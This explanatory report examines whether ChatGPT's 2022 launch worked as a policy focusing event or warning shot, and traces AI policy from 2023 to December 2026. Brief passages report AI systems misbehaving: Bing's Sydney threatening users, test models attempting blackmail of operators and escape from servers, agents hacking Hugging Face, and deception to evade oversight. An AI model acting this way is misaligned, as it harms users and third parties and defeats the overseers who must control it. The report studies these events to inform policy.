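# ChatGPT as a Focusing Event for AI Policy, and Whether a Product Launch Can Serve as a Warning Shot

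## ChatGPT's release and the meaning of "focusing event"

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, AI researchers and executives had signed open letters about the dangers of AI, the US president had issued an executive order on it, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, although no disaster had occurred. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon event that reveals actual or possible harm and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. People who worry about AI use "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. Whether a product launch can be either depends partly on the product.

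### The release

ChatGPT was a modest technical step. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model the company had already tuned to follow written instructions. Both were large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT's underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then tuned it for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these dialogues. Trainers also ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a "reward model" that scores replies. The company then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's replies score higher. OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT the same way, with slightly different data.

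One of OpenAI's examples shows how ChatGPT improved on InstructGPT. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that Columbus had died in 1506, then answered as if he had made the trip. OpenAI warned that the new model still produced plausible-sounding nonsense.

The bigger change was in who could use the technology, because ChatGPT put a text box on a free website. Developers could already build on OpenAI's language models through an API, which lets one program call another. VentureBeat reported that the company had announced another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, two days before ChatGPT.

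OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune, reports that early testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, and that the company turned for a while to expert bots for particular professions. It released the general chatbot after that effort ran into trouble, partly for lack of the right data. According to a press account quoted by Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

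The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). The figure is rough because UBS used outside web-traffic data. By mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026).

### GPT-3 and the idea of a takeoff

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was a much larger technical step. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. No government called a summit about it, and it does not seem to have drawn much press attention either. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier work by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that coverage of AI in leading English-language outlets had been falling since 2018. Most people could not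 have tried GPT-3 at first, because OpenAI admitted developers from a waiting list.

Very powerful AI could arrive through a slow or a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, the world passes through many visible intermediate systems, each somewhat stronger than the last. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful with little or no visible stage in between. "Slow" refers more to these stages than to the time they take, so a slow takeoff might still last only a few years. Some people find the slow version reassuring because they expect the intermediate systems to alert everyone in time. ChatGPT is probably the best-known intermediate system so far, and the reaction to it is already some evidence against that expectation, because the public noticed ChatGPT after missing GPT-3, which was the larger technical step.

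### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's definition

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, problems compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of solutions, which specialists have often developed long before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of who holds power, what interest groups want and how politicians read the national mood. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates hurry to attach their solution to the problem.

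Statistics and feedback from existing programmes can bring a problem to notice, but Kingdon thought they often fall short. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, recount, he argued that problems "need a little push", and he named three things that can supply it:

- a crisis or disaster;
- a powerful symbol that catches on;
- the personal experience of a policymaker.

His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine.

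Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, wanted something he could measure. In 1997 he defined a *potential* focusing event by these conditions:

- it is sudden;
- it is relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the harm is or could be concentrated on a definable place or community of interest;
- policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

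The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska is a textbook example of a focusing event. It broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Events are called "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract or what will result. Many disasters lead to no change. School shootings in the US repeatedly reach the top of the agenda, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they do not often lead to new policy, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) concedes that his theory works only in retrospect. He suggests looking for an event's effects in the two years that follow, which for ChatGPT would be until the end of November 2024.

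In the same conference paper, Birkland proposes dropping Kingdon's symbols and personal experiences from the definition because neither happens at a definable time and place. He also excludes technological changes that seem sudden but tend to build up over time, and events that the main players can plan to their own advantage. Both of these exclusions count against a product launch.

### Does ChatGPT fit?

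ChatGPT's release fits the criterion of simultaneity well, because policymakers and the public could have come across it in the same week, on the same web page. It was also sudden for nearly everyone outside the field, though less so for specialists, who had been using related models for months. Their familiarity matters somewhat, since DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, partly on the basis that experts had expected a pandemic. Whether the release was rare depends on what it is compared with. Companies launch products every day, but UBS knew of no consumer application that had grown as fast.

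ChatGPT's release does not fit the harm part of Birkland's definition well, because the launch was not an accident and had no victims. The definition does include events that only reveal possible harm, and ChatGPT did this for some kinds of harm. Any teacher could see that it would do homework, and anyone who tried could see that it would write a convincing fraudulent email. It revealed far less about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A chatbot that invents facts is poor evidence that a machine could escape human control. People who reached that conclusion in late 2022 were mostly extrapolating from the pace of progress, which they could have done from GPT-3.

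ChatGPT's release had no equivalent of the coastline damaged by an oil spill, and the closest thing to a community it might harm was people who write for a living. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. Users in programming and mathematical occupations tended to join the discussion early and approve of ChatGPT, while those in writing-centred occupations tended to join later and be more sceptical. So a threatened group did form, but at that point it mostly feared future losses.

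Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat the launch as a focusing event, using the term more loosely than Birkland does. They also describe it as carefully staged, which is hard to reconcile with the 100,000-user bet. Altman announced ChatGPT as "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI chose the date and the format but does not seem to have planned the reaction, and in that limited sense the event was outside its control.

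ChatGPT fits better in the categories that Birkland wants to remove. Kingdon held that a symbol reinforces something already under way and captures what people "already sense in a vaguer, more diffuse way". This describes ChatGPT only if government was already concerned with AI before November 2022, and it was. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) coded 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had collected on its AI website. Of these, 57 mentioned ethics. But nearly 96% of the events that Schiff counted in the documents, using a broader definition than Birkland's, were "traditional" ones, such as technical advances, victories at games, military rivalry and adoption by industry. The rest were protests, scandals and disasters, which appeared in only 10 documents.

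Before ChatGPT, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes had already made news, but very few of these incidents turned up in the documents. Schiff was the only coder, and because the documents come mostly from the executive branch, Congress may have been more alert to such incidents. Still, harm to identifiable people barely figured in federal strategy, which suggests that harm alone does not get AI onto an agenda. ChatGPT gave people a specific, familiar object for their general unease about AI, much as the CAT scanner did for worries about medical costs.

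The personal-experience route is also plausible, because trying ChatGPT took a minute and no expertise. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a House resolution, written by ChatGPT from his prompt, that urged Congress to focus on AI. Lieu has a computer science degree and needed little persuading, so the episode is better evidence that a legislator used the tool to make a point to colleagues than that trying it changed anyone's mind.

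DeLeo and colleagues offer another way to classify the launch. They do not sharply distinguish focusing events from indicators, the statistics that document a problem, and they observe that rapidly accumulating indicators can put an issue on the agenda much as a disaster does. Their cases are epidemics such as Ebola in 2014. ChatGPT's user count, which reached an estimated 100 million in two months, was an indicator of this kind.

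### How much attention it drew

Ryazanov and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of press coverage. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. They report a tenfold increase in attention in their abstract, but the monthly averages in their results rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. Even that may be somewhat high. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch. GPT-4 and the first open letter were also released in the second half of the period, in March 2023, so the rise cannot all be attributed to ChatGPT.

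The tone changed as well. A program labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a theft. After the launch, the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Articles also mentioned AI more often, which alone would raise that share, but danger-related labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels. Two annotators then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

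Much of this new worry was about fraud, abuse and other concrete misuse. Vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that performs a wide range of tasks as well as people do, appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, but only because AI coverage grew overall. A reader of general news was therefore far more likely to come across the idea.

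Opinion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more negative over the first two months, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues traced mainly to sceptics joining the conversation. The early enthusiasts largely kept their views, so a shift in tone may not mean that people have changed their minds.

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. Americans stressed defence, Singaporeans economic innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament ethical governance. The Swiss said comparatively little and mostly discussed regulation.

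Debate about AI can grow without the narratives in it changing. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, looking at who the heroes were, who stood to benefit, and whether governments could steer the technology. These narratives hardly changed after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the research institute where Goldmann works. This is compatible with the findings of Suter and colleagues, who tracked the volume of debate as well as its themes. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the Parliament already had a bill to consider and a settled way of talking about it. Kingdon's account of symbols would predict roughly this continuity.

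Swedish politicians stayed rather quiet about AI. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. The number climbed steeply from January 2023. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians 14. Eleven articles, none by politicians, argued mainly about long-term or existential risk, and most of the politicians' articles did not make risk of any kind a central argument. The sample is small, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven. Op-eds are also an incomplete measure of political interest, particularly in an EU member state whose main AI law was being negotiated in Brussels.

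## The policy measures of 2023 and what survived of them

The American and British governments moved faster than Swedish politicians, but a famous resignation and two public warnings from AI researchers and executives came first.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The first warning was an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), published by a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly and verifiably. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable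 doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

The letter has 31,810 signatures. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, lists among the signatories the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the British tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. No leading laboratory announced a pause, although Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that summer.

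On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, confirmed that he had left Google. He wrote on Twitter that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be" (quoted in Electronic Specifier, *Dr Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI dangers as he quits Google*). He also said that he was 75 and it was time to retire.

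The second warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. A pause would have delayed their companies' work by six months, while the statement committed them to nothing. Still, it was remarkable for executives to warn that their own technology might kill everyone. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the same three met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month to discuss existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

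In May the White House also told the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to come back in a month with ideas for rules, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed. In July it announced voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as letting third parties test models before release. Some critics called these toothless. Officials answered that this was what they could get in a month.

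President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Much of it consisted of instructions to the government itself: Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities. The main duty on AI developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. They had to describe:

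- their training runs, and how they secured them;
- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected these from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

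No existing model exceeded the general threshold, so the rule was meant for later ones. A developer whose model crossed it had to inform the government but did not need permission to train or release anything. The presidential order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could use deception to evade "human control or oversight". This was the central worry of the people behind the open letters, the first of which had appeared seven months earlier.

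The AI Safety Summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but accepted no binding obligations. Governments and developers also agreed at the summit to work together on testing models, and the summit produced a plan for an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the government had also encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

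### How much of this ChatGPT caused

People in and around the US government gave ChatGPT much of the credit for the new attention to AI policy. In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN report from June 2023, Diamond writes that the surge of interest in ChatGPT moved AI "from the margins to a central ..." at the White House. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee described a "wake-up call" to him. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the White House science office until the previous summer, thought that ChatGPT served "to democratize the fear" by spreading specialists' existing worries to the general public.

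Biden tried ChatGPT in early April. His aides had it turn a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. His science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, recalled that it also explained the dispute as if to a first grader (Quartz). Biden was impressed, but by Diamond's account the West Wing had already regarded AI as a top priority for weeks, so the demonstration probably strengthened that decision more than it caused it.

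The same accounts include other causes. Jeff Zients, who knew the tech sector well, became chief of staff in February 2023, and one official called him an "accelerator" of the work. Many officials regretted Washington's failure to regulate social media early. Reed had put AI on a list of tech problems at the start of the administration, though in last place. When a privacy bill failed in Congress at the end of 2022, the initiative on tech policy shifted towards the White House, which could act without Congress.

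Officials also had policy work to draw on. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a risk management framework early in 2023. Much of what Kingdon's policy window requires was therefore in place before most officials had tried ChatGPT. But the Blueprint dealt largely with unfair algorithms in areas such as credit, so it does not explain why the president wanted reports on training runs.

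GPT-4 may explain more of the 2023 response than ChatGPT does. The Future of Life Institute did not mention ChatGPT in its pause letter. It asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and cited a paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in that model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also alarmed people in February, when it tried to persuade a New York Times writer to leave his wife. The effects of GPT-4 and ChatGPT are hard to separate, because many people first used GPT-4 through the paid version of ChatGPT, and reporters probably covered GPT-4's release so heavily because ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous.

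The British case is more informative because the government published its position between ChatGPT's release and the summit. Ministers wrote in a March 2023 white paper, four months after the release, that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on large general-purpose models. They also set up a £100 million taskforce, at first largely to build national capability and encourage adoption. By June, Sunak had announced the summit and refocused the taskforce on safety under Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter.

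Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the British shift to a perceived crisis, in which people came to see AI as a threat to humanity. She traces that crisis to the release of prominent models in late 2022 and early 2023, which included GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been famous for months when the white paper appeared, and ministers still saw no need for new rules. Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement, the executives' visit and most of the debate over the pause letter came between then and June. The dates suggest that ChatGPT influenced the British government mainly by giving the people involved in these events an audience.

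The idea of holding a global AI summit in Britain predated ChatGPT. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a summit on AI ethics, to take place in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues describe ChatGPT as "galvanising" concern in Britain, and their chronology supports the word. However, they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of a prominent 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI (the most capable models), so they are also participants in the events they describe. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* also starts from the controversies after ChatGPT's launch. It covers the first international initiatives on generative AI, including a G7 process and the British summit.

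ChatGPT changed the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The member states adopted a negotiating position with provisions on general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for it to have inspired the text. The European Parliament added its own provisions in June 2023. Negotiators later agreed on a special category for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Only a handful of models exceeded the EU threshold at the time. ChatGPT probably made these rules stricter and more prominent.

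The US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that officials were "perhaps anticipating" the release, but this is hard to believe, since even OpenAI did not anticipate the reaction to ChatGPT, and the controls extended restrictions from Donald Trump's first term. The export controls show that governments could take binding action on AI without a popular chatbot to prompt it when the motive was rivalry with China.

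ChatGPT probably affected when governments acted, and how senior the people involved were, more than what governments did. Europe would have had an AI Act anyway, and the US would probably have issued more guidance on bias. But a British prime minister probably would not have hosted a summit on catastrophic risk in 2023 if ChatGPT had flopped.

### What remained by December 2026

Institutions and European law lasted better than promises. The executive order, which had imposed the main American duty on developers, was revoked within fifteen months.

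| Measure | Date | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | None | No pause followed |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | None | No obligations to keep or break |
| Company commitments to the White House | July 2023 | Voluntary | Succeeded by further voluntary pledges in 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Binding, including a duty on developers to report | Revoked in January 2025 |
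| Bletchley Declaration and summits | November 2023 | None | Later summits moved away from safety |
| UK testing institute | November 2023 | Government body; companies give access voluntarily | Active under a new name |
| US testing institute | November 2023 | Government body; voluntary agreements | Active under a new name, with less independence |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreed November 2023 | Advisory | Two full editions |
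| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | Binding | Enforceable since August 2026 |

Attention to AI continued, but much of it moved from danger to opportunity, as the summits show. Safety was still a main theme at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. France renamed the next one the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk there as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. China, which had not signed the Seoul declaration, signed the one in Paris, but the US and Britain refused. India hosted the following summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Governments have kept meeting, as they promised at Bletchley, but safety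 is no longer the central purpose.

The voluntary commitments expanded at first and later weakened. In Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI promised to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their models tolerable. This was more specific than the White House commitments of 2023, and several companies already had such frameworks. But companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, The Next Web reported that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited the decision. The statement was organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose first statement Anthropic's chief executive had signed in 2023.

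Biden's order was fragile because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order alone. It came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). Congress could have put the order's reporting duty into a statute, but CNN reported in 2026 that it had still passed no overall law on AI.

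The testing institute outlasted the order. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the institute's testing of unreleased models to the process that the Biden administration set up. In May 2026 the Commerce Department expanded this work through new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In June Trump signed his own order, which created a voluntary framework for vetting top models for national security risks (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI*, 2026). Tech Policy Press notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

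The centre has survived, but without much independence. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre can still tell officials what its tests find, but it cannot warn the public without publishing the results.

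Britain's institute has fared better. The government gave it £100 million, far more than its American or European counterparts received, and it hired well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it "moves as quickly as a tech startup". The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and in December 2026 the institute published results from testing an Anthropic model before release. But it cannot compel companies to cooperate. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before winning the 2024 election, but Ritchie and colleagues found no such law by July 2025. In December 2026 Business Quarter reported that the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles first.

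The International AI Safety Report has also continued. About 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition under Bengio, with operational support from the British government, according to *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025). A second edition followed in February 2026. The report can only inform governments, and RUSI recounts that the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of the first edition to a back room.

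The EU has the strongest surviving rules. Providers of models above the 10^25 threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. As The Next Web reported that month, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers rest on legislation, so no single leader can quickly revoke them, but they took effect more than five years after the Commission's first proposal and nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

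New York and California have also passed binding laws on frontier models, although a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order.

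## Did ChatGPT do the work of a warning shot?

ChatGPT served partly as a warning shot. It led many people to take powerful AI seriously before any catastrophe, but it gave them little evidence of danger and encouraged companies and investors to speed up AI development.

### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is an event that shows a larger danger is real without itself being a catastrophe. It is effective if it leads to action that reduces that danger. An event can prompt a lot of action while showing very little about the danger, and people can also fail to act on good evidence.

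Several related ideas are easy to confuse with it:

- A focusing event, in Birkland's sense, may reveal harm that is not a sign of anything larger.
- A disaster does serious damage itself, and people may respond only to the damage.
- A near miss is a disaster that narrowly failed to happen. It can serve as a warning shot, but people can also take the escape as proof that the safeguards work.
- In a laboratory demonstration, researchers arrange conditions in which a model might misbehave, so sceptics can blame the set-up.

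*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how researchers could stage scenarios that work as convincing warning shots. In tests so far, models have tried to blackmail their operators and escape from their servers, but *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the world's response as "a collective shrug", perhaps partly because the behaviour was rare and the scenarios contrived.

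The EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves the term "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more worried about later catastrophes. It calls any event that raises concern a "warning sign", so by its definitions ChatGPT was at most a warning sign. The term is now used more broadly. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI applied it to a 2026 incident, far short of a global catastrophe, in which its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

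The metaphor is also imperfect. A guard fires a warning shot to communicate a threat, and the person who hears it knows what it means. Nobody launched ChatGPT to threaten anyone, and people had to work out for themselves what it meant.

### Gwern's objection

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, alarmed people by threatening to kill users or report them to the police. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) that the reaction to Sydney shows why there will be no warning shots. Gwern writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, it comes before anything terrible has happened, so people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry once there is a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular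 evidence.

Gwern expects early failures to look amateurish or even adorable, because weak systems will produce them. The threats made by Microsoft's chatbot Sydney were funny because it could not carry them out. Microsoft kept patching it, people set its outbursts to music, and in August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". People disagree in the same way about the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, which some cite as evidence of danger and others as evidence that the system held. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had learned to live with a series of earlier faults because nothing bad had followed.

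The best reply to the charge of circularity is that people can decide beforehand what would count as a warning shot. Whether an event met a written criterion is then largely a matter of fact. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests getting politicians, military leaders and others to agree in advance that a particular event would be a tipping point for action. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), three researchers describe a framework for tracking warning shots about loss of control and reporting them to policymakers. Agreeing in advance does not make anyone keep the agreement, however, and AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness.

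The best-known criterion ChatGPT might have met was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. But Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a test of intelligence, and no government had promised to act if a machine passed.

### Eight criteria, applied to ChatGPT

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for predicting whether an event will work as a warning shot. They applied the criteria to possible future events, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The grades for ChatGPT below are this report's own judgement, and some are debatable.

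| Criterion | What it requires | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent the larger danger | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Partly met: more amazement than fear |
| Sudden | People experience it as a distinct moment | Met |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what its audience thought plausible | Met for the public, less so for specialists |
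| Attributable | People see AI as the cause | Met |
| Backlash | It produces hostility to further AI development rather than enthusiasm | Mostly not met |
| Available response | A developed policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Partly met |

ChatGPT does unusually well on attribution because it was clearly AI. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus, by contrast, might never be traced to AI.

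ChatGPT does worst on the backlash criterion. Far more people used it in its first two months than ever signed the pause letter. These are very different acts, but the gap gives some idea of how much more enthusiasm than alarm there was. The criterion is open to dispute because it assumes that the right response is to restrain AI development. Someone who mainly wants governments to test new models could count Britain's testing institute as a success, even without much public hostility.

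Governments had proposals ready for biased algorithms but far fewer for catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. No government had prepared the moratorium the pause letter asked for, and officials had to put together measures such as the US reporting requirement within months.

The criteria also don't require the event to be good evidence of the danger. The attribution criterion requires only that people believe AI was responsible. An event could therefore meet all eight criteria and still mislead people about the danger. ChatGPT met most of them but revealed little about whether AI could escape human control.

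### Elmore's case for ChatGPT

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks ChatGPT was a good warning shot for people whose beliefs had prepared them for it. Elmore was working in another field when it came out, but knew the debates in linguistics and computer science about whether a machine could master human language. Many linguists thought this would require built-in rules of grammar, but ChatGPT could hold a conversation even though its developers hadn't programmed any in. Elmore concluded that making models larger would probably produce much of the rest of human thinking, and that AI more capable than people would arrive within Elmore's lifetime. Elmore quit that job and started PauseAI US some months later.

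Elmore compares these earlier beliefs to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT knocked over. Without them, an event might shock people, but they would not know what to do. Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients through the machines it controls. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. On this view, advocates should explain the danger now, because the effect of any later warning will depend on how well people already understand the danger.

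The argument is persuasive about how people learn from events, though a single career change is weak evidence about the public. It also supports part of Gwern's objection, because if the conclusion depends so heavily on prior beliefs, people with different beliefs will draw different conclusions. Someone who had spent years looking for a profitable use for language models was just as well prepared for ChatGPT and probably took it as a reason to invest. GPT-3 had already provided much of the evidence about scale in 2020, but ChatGPT added direct experience of it, which seems to have mattered even to someone who knew the theory.

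One reader of Elmore's argument agreed that ChatGPT had set off a flurry of policymaking but thought that little of it had lasted. That is about right for the US, but it understates how much lasted in the EU.

*Will there be warning shots?* also holds that a response depends on people who are already prepared. Its example is the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The paper uses this example to argue that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. But the example also shows that a shock can help whichever group is best prepared, even if that group's plan has little to do with the shock.

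### The commercial race

Technology companies were better prepared for ChatGPT than safety advocates were. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February, and Microsoft launched the new Bing the next day. Bing's chatbot, Sydney, which alarmed many people, was thus an early product of the race that ChatGPT had started.

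In *Big Tech Doesn’t Just Build the Tools. It Shapes the Rules* (NUS, 2026), the policy scholar Araz Taeihagh notes that AI-related capital spending drove about half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. When growth depends this heavily on one industry, the government has a strong reason not to slow that industry down. ChatGPT was not the only cause of the spending, since later models and competition with China also contributed.

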